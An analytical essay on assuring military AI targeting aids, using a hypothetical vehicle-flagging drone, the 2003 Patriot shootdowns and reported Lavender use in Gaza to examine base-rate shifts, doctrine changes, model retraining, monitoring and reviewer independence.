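Recording flags without showing them takes little effort. The drone sees 500 civilian vehicles a day at the front line, so two days of flying provide as many sightings as a test of G4 with 1,000 vehicles, although the same lorry may appear several times. It is harder to find out what each vehicle really was, since an analyst with the same video may repeat the model's mistake.

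Each expansion of the drone's permitted use should require a signature, but restricting its use should not. If a supervisor finds operators accepting too many planted errors, the drone should return to giving only warnings until the duty holder has reviewed the results. Without that rule, staged release only expands the drone's use, and a commander used to requesting strikes based on its flags will resist giving them up.

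### How independent the reviewers are

Nuclear regulation keeps the people who grant permission apart from the people who want it. Military reviewers are closer to the forces they review, to differing degrees:

| Reviewer | Position | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | A public body separate from the plant's operator | Can refuse consent, order a shutdown and prosecute |
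| UK Defence Safety Authority | Inside the Ministry of Defence, outside the commands that operate equipment | Can order an activity to stop |
| US operational test office (DOT&E) | Inside the Pentagon, with a legal duty to report to Congress | Can't veto a weapon, but a major programme needs its report before full-rate production |
| Reviewers under Directive 3000.09 | Senior officials in the Pentagon's own leadership | Can refuse approval, subject to a waiver |

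The Defence Safety Authority comes closest to a nuclear regulator, because the people it regulates can't overrule it on their own. But the ministry employs both them and the Authority. If the ministry breaks safety law, the civilian Health and Safety Executive can only issue a formal censure. It can't prosecute the ministry as it could a company, because Crown bodies have immunity.

The American test office has a stronger link to the legislature but fewer staff to use it. Cuts since 2025 have abolished the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies, and its deputies have lost their rank, which was roughly equal to that of a two-star general. Defense News reports that the office oversees only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast acquisition route, and that its staff fear the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. Such a route would be attractive for an AI drone.

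Independence is weakest around the under secretary for research and engineering, who sets up the board that can waive requirements and also takes part in the first review of autonomous weapons. Since August 2025, the same official has also supervised the CDAO, which runs Responsible AI and previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. One person could therefore be responsible for speeding up a weapon, waiving some of its requirements and approving its development. An official whom the department judges by speed will tend to see a doubtful test result as a reason to proceed, even when acting in good faith.

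The June memorandum also moves testing into the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of the contract. According to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the Biden administration had sent frontier models to a civilian standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for voluntary testing. Military testers know more about how soldiers will use a model, and a contract can compel a supplier where a voluntary scheme can't, but a civilian body has less to lose by reporting that a popular system doesn't work.

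### What secrecy does to outside scrutiny

Some secrecy is necessary because an enemy who read the drone's safety case would learn which camouflage defeats the model and how many flags an operator can handle. But secrecy also hides weak arguments, especially those for the systems that could kill the most people.

Secrecy can obstruct even reviewers who have clearance. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where sensitive projects are likely to need them. The Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A reviewer of such a model faces the supplier's commercial secrecy as well as the project's military secrecy.

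Outsiders mostly see evidence about process. In Britain, 17 organisations have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and the ministry's AI ethics panel, which includes outside critics, has met ten times. The ministry's report gives no error rate for any system and does not name any system that a reviewer rejected. In the United States, Congress receives yearly reports on approvals of lethal autonomous weapons, but prompt notice of waivers became mandatory only under a new law. As of 30 June, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set up the AI committee that Congress wanted by 1 April.

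Governments could publish more without helping an enemy. A yearly count of systems approved, refused, waived and restricted would not reveal any system's weaknesses, but it would let readers question a reviewer who had never refused one. The drone's duty holder could also publish the claims in its safety case without the figures. Readers would then see that the case relied on operators to reject wrong flags, and could ask whether anyone had tested the operators in traffic like the town's.

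## When doctrine or the place of use changes

A release document can fix the drone's flying height, camera and model version, but it has much less control over who drives along the road below or what a commander does with the model's flags.

Suppose half of 1,000 vehicles at the front line are military. The model flags 485 vehicles as military, and 475 of those flags (98%) are correct. The front then moves forward 30 kilometres, and farmers and traders come home. The drone still runs the same software in its approved area, but now only 20 in 1,000 vehicles there are military. The model flags 19 of them and about 20 of the 980 civilian vehicles, so about half its flags are wrong.

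The model is 47.5 times as likely to flag a military vehicle as a civilian one (95% divided by 2%), so a flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 47.5. At the front, even odds become 47.5 to 1. On the busier road, odds of 1 to 49 become roughly 1 to 1. An operator who used to reject one flag in 49 must now reject about half, although nothing on the screen looks different. American air defence crews faced much longer odds in 2003.

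### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those its computer classifies as hostile. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Army accepted a high risk of mistakes in Safeguard because it expected to use the system only in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and when it entered service in 1984, crews had guidance not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step. Experts still dispute how many Iraqi missiles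 Patriot hit, but the Army left the war confident and kept relying on automatic mode.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. The RAF's board of inquiry found a series of failed safeguards, set out in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004):

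| What the crew's safeguards relied on | What the board found |
|---|---|
| The software's criteria fit the local threat | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them |
| Friendly aircraft answer an electronic query | The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two modes in use |
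| The crew can see the wider air picture | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| Flight routes avoid the batteries | The planners had not allowed for where the batteries were or where their missiles could reach |
| The crew question the computer | The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |

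The board put the time available at about a minute, although *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. According to FlightGlobal, the crew were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had engaged a real missile the day before. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. An audit of whether they obeyed their orders would have found nothing wrong, because the orders allowed the shot.

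Commanders responded by putting Patriot launchers on standby, so that automatic mode could not fire without a second check. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for its target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot. The commanders had added the standby step for safety, but apparently nobody had worked out how it would interact with automatic mode.

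#### A good error rate and a bad record

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy missiles among some 41,000 coalition sorties. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft. That is only about one for every 20,000 sorties, but it is 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, because there were so few enemy missiles to engage. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2% of engagements. The comparison is rough, since many sorties never came near a battery, but it shows how a doctrine suited to heavy missile attack could fail when nearly everything in the air is friendly.

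The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic protocol would be needed against heavy attacks but was a poor match for Iraq, and it recommended more operator control. It called the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. A blanket ban on automatic mode would have put that protection at risk. Narrower rules for self-defence would have reduced it little, since Patriot never engaged a missile of the kind the crew thought they saw.

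According to Hawley, operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but training and procedures did not reflect the results. Developers assumed that operators would compensate, and nobody tested that assumption, while the Army was teaching operators to trust the computer. Safety-case notation forbids this kind of circular argument, in which the software depends on the crew and the crew depends on the software. Hawley had predicted such accidents in 1992 and may see them as vindication, but the RAF board and the Defense Science Board made similar criticisms of training and automation.

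### Lavender and the settings chosen by policy

Patriot doctrine failed to keep up with a new setting. In Gaza, commanders changed how they used a targeting system within weeks, according to Israeli intelligence officers.

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) drew on six unnamed officers who had used AI in the war. They described software that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Israeli military disputes this account. If the officers are right, people decided the most dangerous settings:

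- **Status.** Lavender had been an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred names and judged 90% correct, the army let officers treat its output almost as an order.
- **Threshold.** On days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings. At its peak, the list held 37,000 names.
- **Time for review.** One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man.
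- **Civilian deaths.** Officers could kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one low-ranking militant. The limit "went up and down" and was once as low as five, according to an officer quoted in The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024).

The 90% figure applied, at best, to the threshold used when staff took the sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 people score above a high threshold and 90% of them are militants. Lowering the threshold adds 10,000 names, half of them militants. The longer list is only 77% correct, although the software is the same and the original check was accurate. The Guardian also reports a pre-war estimate of 25,000 to 30,000 members for Hamas's armed wing. By that estimate, a list of 37,000 would have to include at least 7,000 people from outside the armed wing, though some may have belonged to Islamic Jihad.

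The 20-second check could not fix this, because a civilian man whom Lavender had marked by mistake would always pass a check that the target was male. Claim G5 in the drone's safety case is that operators reject nearly all wrong flags. The equivalent claim for Lavender would be false for men, half the adult population, however carefully officers worked.

The limit on civilian deaths mattered more than the error rate. In 100 strikes with a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike, a 10% error rate means ten wrongly chosen targets and up to 1,500 other civilian deaths. A perfect model would have prevented the ten mistaken strikes and up to 160 deaths. Lowering the limit from 15 to five would have prevented up to 1,000. These figures are upper bounds, not counts of people killed. A safety case confined to misidentification would therefore miss most of the danger, because it would leave legal review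 to address the deaths that commanders had accepted in advance.

#### The Israeli military's response

The Israel Defense Forces call the reports false. The IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence, and says its output cannot be the sole basis for choosing a target. Under its procedures, an analyst examines each target independently, another intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using AI that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. It said that it assesses expected civilian harm for each strike and that its legal policy on who may be attacked did not change during the war. It also denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

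Part of the disagreement is between what the rules require and what officers say they did, so both accounts could be accurate on that point. The denial about prediction is harder to reconcile with the evidence. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli commander described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set the threshold. He did not name Lavender, and he insisted that people made the final decisions.

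Other reporting supports the claim that policy changed. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, noted that the military appeared to have become more willing to accept civilian casualties. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judged that the tools had done more for speed than for accuracy. Neither source establishes how long officers spent on each name. The Cove argues that the main problem remains whichever figures are right, because the procedures were either inadequate for the pace or adequate but too poorly documented to survive independent review. Either failure has much the same effect on a safety case, because a reviewer can't give credit for checks that nobody can show took place.

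### New rules, new owners and new connections

New rules of engagement could quickly change the drone's risk, even with the same model and operators. The earlier estimate of one mistaken strike every 25 days in the town assumed that only one in 100 of the wrong flags that operators accept leads to a strike. If the enemy breaks through, new orders might allow artillery to fire on any flag an operator accepts. If the artillery can fire on all of them, there could be four mistaken strikes a day, 100 times the earlier estimate.

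Giving the drone to an ally changes several things at once. The ally may count armed police as military, give one operator four screens, or fight among different civilian vehicles. Its soldiers can rerun the model's tests if they receive the images, but some images may be too secret to share. The British operators' trial results would be weak evidence of how well the ally's operators would perform.

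The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by a partner's model. The commander asks a legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" American, British and NATO policies use different words for human control, and The Cove observes that in practice Australian commanders work to whatever standard the partner has built into the tool. The tool may also have settings that nobody has mentioned. For example, a partner with many analysts might choose a low threshold for raising flags because the analysts can check them. An ally with few analysts would then get the same wrong flags without enough people to check them.

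A decision aid can become part of the strike process without anyone formally ordering the change. The drone's screen might at first show a flag that an operator reads out over the radio. An engineer might later make the software fill in the artillery's request form to save typing. The operator still presses a button, but no longer has a natural moment to reconsider. The order to ready the launchers in 2003 had similarly taken on a new meaning, though on paper it was still only a preparation.

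One AI system's output can also become another's input. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes four digital tools that Israel has used in Gaza. One monitors evacuation through mobile phones, the Gospel lists buildings to attack, Lavender rates people, and "Where's Daddy?" is meant to detect when a target is in a particular place. According to +972 Magazine, officers copied names from target lists into the tracking software and waited for an alert that someone had come home. One officer said he had added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

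If a list is right about 90% of names, a tracker finds the right person 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, 81% of strikes would be aimed at a correctly identified person who is there. Errors can be harder to notice when both systems use the same data. For example, if a militant gives his phone to his brother, the list marks the phone's user and the tracker then places that user at home. The tracker's result is not independent evidence that the list is right, because both systems follow the same phone. An officer told +972 Magazine that mistakes involving phones that had changed hands were common.

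The drone could also be caught in a feedback loop. Suppose planning software sends drones wherever earlier flights raised the most flags. A road full of horseboxes, which the model mistakes for launchers, would attract more flights, produce more flags and look increasingly like an enemy supply route. Testing each program separately could miss this problem, so somebody has to write a safety argument for the combination.

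### Writing doctrine into the safety case

One remedy is to make doctrine a condition of approval. In the safety case, engineers would list the force's use of the system as context, along with the camera and the weather, and approval would lapse if that use changed. For the drone, the conditions might be that operators have 90 seconds for each flag, that every strike needs a second source, and that flags never go straight to an artillery unit.

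Patriot is a discouraging precedent because the Army had written guidance against using automatic mode but stopped following it after one apparently successful war. A condition needs a named owner, a stated consequence if it fails, and a fallback for when equipment is missing. The crew that shot down the Tornado could hardly have switched off their battery while its communications equipment was at sea or in the air, since troops needed protection from missiles. A useful condition would have said that a battery without a data link may fire at ballistic missiles but not in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. Even that rule would have carried a risk, since a real anti-radiation missile could have killed the crew.

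A second remedy is a separate module for each operation. The AI Now Institute argues that military AI can be assessed only for specific uses and contexts. A module for Iraq would have required assessors to identify which anti-radiation missiles Iraq actually had. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter given what Iraq had.

For the drone, a force could produce a module for the busier road in about a week. The model raises about 20 wrong flags there a day, so five days of recorded flights would supply 100, provided analysts could establish what each vehicle was. Each operator could examine those 100 in two and a half hours, mixed with correct flags and spread over a few more sessions. Until the module is ready, the force could use flags only to warn patrols. A more likely problem than delay is that an overworked author copies the front-line module and changes the place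 name, so a reviewer should ask first for the new evidence.

A third remedy is a rule that a change of orders triggers a review. Orders change every day in a war, so a rule that covered all of them would soon be ignored. It should cover changes that affect a claim in the safety case:

| Change | What it puts in doubt | Before strikes based on flags continue |
|---|---|---|
| Operators get 30 seconds per flag instead of 90 | G5, that operators reject nearly all wrong flags | Trials at the new pace |
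| One source is enough for a strike | G2, that wrong flags very rarely lead to a strike | The duty holder decides whether to accept the higher risk |
| Flags fill in the artillery's request form | G2, and the rule that an operator must confirm each flag | Engineers and operators test the whole sequence |
| An ally takes over the drone | Every claim that depends on people or place | The ally writes its own module |
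| The drone flies at a different height within its limits | Nothing | No review |

The Cove proposes a similar trigger for legal reviews, but it would apply when somebody updates or replaces the model. It would have missed the changes described here, because the software stayed the same. A trigger tied to orders would also miss some changes, because practice can drift without an order. Hawley writes that Patriot's developers and users "edged into" their situation over 25 years. A drone crew might cut its checks from 90 seconds to 60, then 40, as the flags kept proving right.

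Safety measures need checking as well. Nobody should need permission to stop using flags for strikes, but the standby order of 2003 left automatic mode on and made a harmless-sounding order the trigger for firing. According to *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), another article by Hawley, the Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from engaging until an operator explicitly consents.

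### Whether a commander at war would be bound

The conditions in a safety case bind a commander only if somebody with authority puts them into the rules of engagement or engineers build them into the equipment. Weapon Safe is an example of the second approach. It is harder to forget than written guidance, but a commander can still tell operators to consent to everything.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This bound the Army's commanders because only the Air Force could give permission to fire, but it was a crude measure. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask first, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If it had, the restriction might have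 caused more deaths than the shootdowns.

Commanders would probably break an absolute rule in a crisis, and perhaps they should. A battalion commander about to be overrun by an armoured column will use the flags without a second source, and few people would blame the commander. British rules already provide clearances for operational emergencies. A better rule would let the commander depart from a condition by signing for the exception and giving a reason and an expiry time, perhaps 72 hours. The old limits would then return unless a more senior officer renewed the exception. Commanders will sometimes sign without much thought, as those running the 2026 Iran campaign reportedly set aside warnings about old intelligence. Investigators could at least see from the signature when the context changed and who changed it.

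Checking is the weaker half of the proposal. Several official inquiries examined the Patriot shootdowns, but only after they had happened. The RAF board credited the US Army with excellent cooperation, but *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. The inquiries also didn't ensure that anyone acted. Crews made similar mistakes when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, and Hawley reports that the request to release the software took little account of those mistakes.

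In Britain, the Defence Safety Authority supervises safety but does not write rules of engagement, and the legal advisers who see those rules change are not trained to notice when an error rate no longer applies. The most practical checker might be a safety engineer at the operational headquarters who reads every change to the orders alongside the lawyers and reports to the Authority instead of the commander. The engineer would need access to the targeting logs and the power to suspend strikes based on the system's flags until the duty holder had decided whether to resume them. Commanders would resist giving an engineer that power during a battle. They could reasonably ask to limit any suspension to a few hours, which would be long enough to ask how many of the vehicles on the road are now civilian.

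## Model updates, monitoring and withdrawal

Unlike an order to move the drone, which changes the context of its safety case, a model update changes the system itself. Suppose enemy crews start welding metal cages over their missile launchers, and the drone's model, which learned from pictures of bare launchers, stops recognising the caged ones. The developers add pictures of caged launchers to the training images and retrain it. The new version may recognise caged launchers but be worse at something the old version did well.

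### What a retrained model can lose

The model uses the same weights to classify every kind of vehicle, so training that improves its recognition of launchers can also change how it classifies lorries. Engineers call the severe form of this "catastrophic forgetting". A milder form is the "negative flip", in which the new version misclassifies an image that the old version classified correctly.

Negative flips can occur even when a model improves overall. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) tested updates on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. After one update that added new categories, the error rate on the old categories fell from 25.6% to 22.3%. The new model corrected about 9.4% of these images but newly misclassified 6.1%. Special training methods reduce negative flips but do not eliminate them. In another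 test, the best method cut them from 9.2% of images to 6.0%.

Keeping the old training data does not prevent negative flips either. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that retraining on old and new data together, the straightforward way to update a model, produces many of them. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how a model can also keep its correct answers after an update but become easier to fool. The drone's team would therefore have to repeat its camouflage tests as well as its accuracy tests.

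The Ministry of Defence requires projects to test both old and new behaviours after an update. Tests of old behaviours, called regression tests, are routine for conventional software, where engineers can often show that a change to one part does not affect another. After retraining a model, the team has to assume that any of its behaviours may have changed.

### Updating the drone in two weeks

Some wartime systems change within weeks. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Its engineers then upgrade every sensor remotely. Ukrainian developers also retrain target-recognition models frequently to keep up with decoys and camouflage. An RAF air commodore quoted by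 Breaking Defense put the time between versions 1.1 and 1.2 at eight weeks. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* reports that Russia modifies its Geran attack drones in weeks rather than years.

The US Navy now updates the models on its undersea drones faster. Defense and Munitions reports that retraining a model now takes two weeks instead of 12 months, and deploying it takes two weeks instead of six months. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* describes a 2023 exercise in which updates took a few days. These figures measure only speed, and a model updated this quickly could still fail to recognise a type of mine that it recognised before the update.

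Suppose the drone's old model wrongly flagged 12 of 1,000 civilian vehicles in its test, the most that G4 allows in a test of that size. The retrained model also wrongly flags 12, so it passes. But eight of those 12 are cattle trucks, whose slatted sides look like cages from above, and the old model never flagged a cattle truck. The new model so fails the requirement for H1, which applies the 2% limit to each common type of vehicle. Operators who learned to reject horseboxes have also had no practice with cattle trucks. The team can find this problem only by comparing the two versions vehicle by vehicle.

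| Evidence for the old version | Does it still count? | What the team must do |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests of the aircraft and radio | Yes, if only the model's weights changed | Confirm that nothing else changed |
| Proof that no position reaches the artillery before an operator confirms the flag | Yes, if the surrounding software is identical | Compare the files |
| Evidence that patrols have other means of warning | Yes | Nothing |
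| Tests of wrong flags (G4 and H1) | The images do, but the results do not | Rerun the tests and add new images |
| Tests on launchers | Only the images of bare launchers do | Rerun them and photograph caged launchers |
| Operator trials (G5) | Only for errors that both versions make | Repeat them with the new version's errors |

Recorded video saves the most time. If the force has kept a month of footage from the town, the new model can process it overnight and produce about 600 wrong flags, as many as it would produce in a month of flights. If analysts have already identified the vehicles the old model flagged, they need to examine only the new model's flags on vehicles the old model didn't flag.

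Suppose the team spends five days photographing cages, one day retraining and one day testing, and then discovers the cattle trucks. Another round of retraining and testing takes two days, operator trials take four, and the duty holder's review of the results takes one. The update is ready on day 14, and a second failure would make it late.

Even then, the team may have too few real images of caged launchers to show that the new model misses fewer than 5% of them. It is still better than the old model, which misses nearly all of them. A sensible compromise would be to run both for a while, using the new one to warn patrols and the old one for strike requests, since a wrong warning does less harm than a wrong strike.

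#### How much old evidence is worth

Statisticians have tried to calculate how far old evidence can replace new tests. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. The assessors want to show that it fails in no more than one traffic scenario in 1,000. They start 80% sure that its failure rate in each season is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The method uses the least favourable prior belief that fits these assumptions.

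After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessors can be 84% confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 90%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. In this example, a winter scenario therefore adds on average about an eighth as much as a summer one, and further winter scenarios add less and less.

The method does not yet cover changes to the software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies similar reasoning to new versions of a self-driving car, but assessors must still start with a belief about how the new version compares with the old one. Such a belief is easier to justify when the weather improves than when the model is retrained. The drone's team would have to base it on regression tests, so evidence from the old version could shorten later trials but not replace those tests.

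### Keeping the safety case current

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends reviewing and reissuing the safety case after every design change. It adds that not updating a system can be riskier than updating it, for instance when engineers have found a critical flaw. At one update every two weeks, the drone's team would reissue its safety case 26 times a year, and few duty holders would read each version closely.

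#### Indicators tied to claims

A safety performance indicator is a measurement attached to a particular claim, with a threshold beyond which the claim is in doubt. For G5, it could be the share of planted wrong flags that operators reject. If that share drops below the threshold, the duty holder knows to reopen G5 without rereading the whole document.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses test results from before deployment as a starting estimate and updates it with counts from operation, using Bayesian inference. The method can react slowly if performance changes suddenly. Suppose operators rejected 87 of 100 planted flags in trials but only 42 of 60 in the first month after an update. The combined rate is 81% (129 of 160), which looks acceptable even though the rate since the update is only 70%. The team should check whether the new counts are consistent with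 the old ones before combining them.

#### Safety cases linked to live data

In a dynamic safety case, software links each claim to its evidence and marks the claim as unsupported when the evidence goes out of date. Loading a new model onto the drone would immediately put G4 and G5 in doubt, because their test reports are for the old version. Lee and colleagues report that dynamic safety cases are hard to run at scale because live systems produce too much evidence, software cannot easily revise an argument when a model's behaviour changes, and there are no common standards for handling the evidence or revising the argument. They leave these problems to future work, so dynamic safety cases remain mostly a research idea for large AI systems.

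Even limited automation would help. Software can reliably detect when a test report refers to the wrong model and leave a person to decide whether the safety argument still holds. Automatically rewriting the argument would be riskier, because it could produce a tidy new one that nobody had questioned.

#### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get some future changes approved in advance. In a "predetermined change control plan", the maker describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application each time. In 2020 the agency authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with such a plan. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal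 basis in 2022. This shows that a regulator can work with approved plans, but it is weaker evidence that the updated devices are safer.

A plan for the drone might allow developers to add new military vehicles to the training images, provided the new model passes every test for wrong flags and operators pass trials on its new errors. The plan would not cover a new camera, a new kind of terrain or any change to how flags reach the artillery. Because the enemy's next disguise is unknown, the plan could approve only a type of change and a way of testing it.

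The plan should require each version to be compared with a fixed limit as well as with the version before it. If a rule allows each update to raise the rate of wrong flags by 0.1 percentage points, a year of fortnightly updates could raise it from 2% to 4.6% without any single update breaking the rule.

### Monitoring the model in use

The Ministry of Defence lets each project decide how often to monitor its system. Monitoring the system's surroundings is easier than monitoring the model's performance. In a demonstration reported by the Kyiv Independent, light rain blurred the camera's view on an AI-guided attack drone and sent it off course. Simple software could measure each image's sharpness and raise an alarm when an image is too blurry.

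*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a common way to use such alarms in self-driving cars. A "doer" channel drives the car, a "checker" monitors it, and a "fallback" takes over if the checker detects a problem. The 2020 study of operational testing notes that the checker and a fallback that stops the car may not need machine learning, so engineers could verify them by conventional methods. On the drone, a checker could monitor the light, height and image sharpness, and the fallback would be plain video with strike requests blocked.

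This kind of checker can detect bad conditions but not wrong answers. A cattle truck photographed in perfect light would pass every check even if the model misidentified it. Developers can add a detector for images unlike those in the training set, but it would not flag the truck if that set contained plenty of cattle trucks.

#### When nobody knows the right answer

To measure performance directly, the force has to know what each vehicle was. The quickest substitute is to count the flags that operators reject. In the town, the model raises about 20 wrong flags a day. If operators catch 80% of them, they reject about 16. Suppose the force investigates whenever operators reject more than 25 flags in a day. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in three months. If the model's error rate doubled, the chance of triggering an investigation on the first day would be about 87%.

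The alarm would probably stay silent if operators became less careful at the same time. With 40 wrong flags a day and a catch rate of 40%, operators would still reject 16, but the number they accepted would rise from four to 24. Planted flags would reveal the lower catch rate, because the force knows the right answer for each one. The force therefore needs both measurements.

Missed vehicles are harder to count because the model doesn't flag them for an analyst to examine. In the town, ten vehicles in 1,000 are military and the model misses one in twenty of those, so an analyst would have to check about 2,000 vehicles to find one miss. At ten seconds per vehicle, that takes more than five hours. The analyst could save time by concentrating on places where other intelligence had reported military vehicles, but the result would apply only to those places.

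### Who decides when to retrain

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether American rules specify when monitoring should lead to action. They studied the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software, along with related guidance. They took a hypothetical targeting system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals through the pathway's planning stage. For comparison, they did the same with a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. They then rated the guidance on each of five subjects as explicit, partial or absent.

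For the targeting system, only testing and evaluation was rated "explicit", and even then much of the detail came from supplementary documents. Data, cybersecurity and traceability, lifecycle management and human oversight were all rated "partial". For the flight planner, the existing guidance was generally sufficient.

Lugo and Davis found useful provisions for lifecycle management in a White House budget office memorandum, including continued monitoring, returning to an earlier version, and performance standards that each new version must meet. But the guidance does not explain how to detect drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, or how much drift should trigger retraining. It also does not clearly define when a changed model must be reauthorised. Lugo and Davis warn that a project may therefore treat a major model change as an ordinary software update.

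The Pentagon has published principles on accountability and on people's ability to override a system, but the pathway does not require a plan for human oversight or a dedicated review of it. Projects also do not have to record which data, weights and software went into each release. Without that record, it could be impossible to return confidently to a version that worked.

One analyst, the author with experience of defence purchasing, did all the coding. The study concerns written guidance for an imaginary project, so it can't show how often real projects miss these steps. Its findings are consistent with GAO's survey, which also found uncertainty about monitoring after deployment. Lugo and Davis propose a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with plans that define the triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and renewed approval.

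#### The British contracting gap

Britain has clearer requirements but lacks contract terms to enforce them. CSIS points out that the Ministry of Defence's AI directive requires monitoring and renewed assurance after changes, but the ministry's standard contract conditions were written for patents, designs and technical documents, and do not cover training data or model weights. Since April 2026, AI purchases can also go through a three-month fast-track process, so a project could sign a contract quickly and later find that it has no right to the data it needs for retraining.

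CSIS recommends agreeing on retraining triggers when the contract is signed, including signs of drift, operators' incident reports, changes in the system's surroundings and new defence policy. It also recommends funded monitoring throughout a system's life and a faster approval route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data within the same operating conditions. A new design or place of use would count as a material change and need fuller review.

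The distinction is useful, but it classifies an update by what the developers put in rather than by its effects. The update that added the caged launchers would count as fresh data from the same place, even though it changed which civilians were at risk. A better rule would treat an update as routine only after regression tests show few new errors and no common type of civilian vehicle above its error limit.

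CSIS would give routine retraining decisions to the Responsible AI Senior Officer, whose role does not include certifying individual systems. For the drone, the officer could decide when to start retraining, but the duty holder should decide whether the retrained drone is fit to fly.

### Incident reports and lost evidence

Many aviation authorities collect pilots' reports of near misses to find faults before anyone dies. For a drone that flags targets, a near miss could be a wrong flag that an operator accepted but a supervisor stopped before a strike. Every copy of that version of the model will make the same mistake, so the report should reach all units using it as quickly as a warning about a cracked wing would.

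Lessons from one project do not automatically reach others. Lugo and Davis cite research on high-reliability software organisations in which failures recurred because lessons remained informal. They suggest reviewing lessons at fixed points in the purchasing process and using them in later decisions.

Combat destroys much of the evidence an investigator would need. A strike can burn the vehicle beyond recognition, and the enemy may hold the site for months. A one-way attack drone destroys its own recorder, and jamming may prevent any drone from sending back video. Secrecy limits who may see the evidence that survives, and members of the unit may have reason to report a doubtful strike as a success.

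The number of incident reports can be misleading. If people report one mistaken strike in 20, 40 mistaken strikes produce two reports, and a unit that doubles its reporting rate will appear to have become twice as dangerous. Forces should judge a model on planted flags and random checks of recorded video, and use incident reports mainly to discover kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for.

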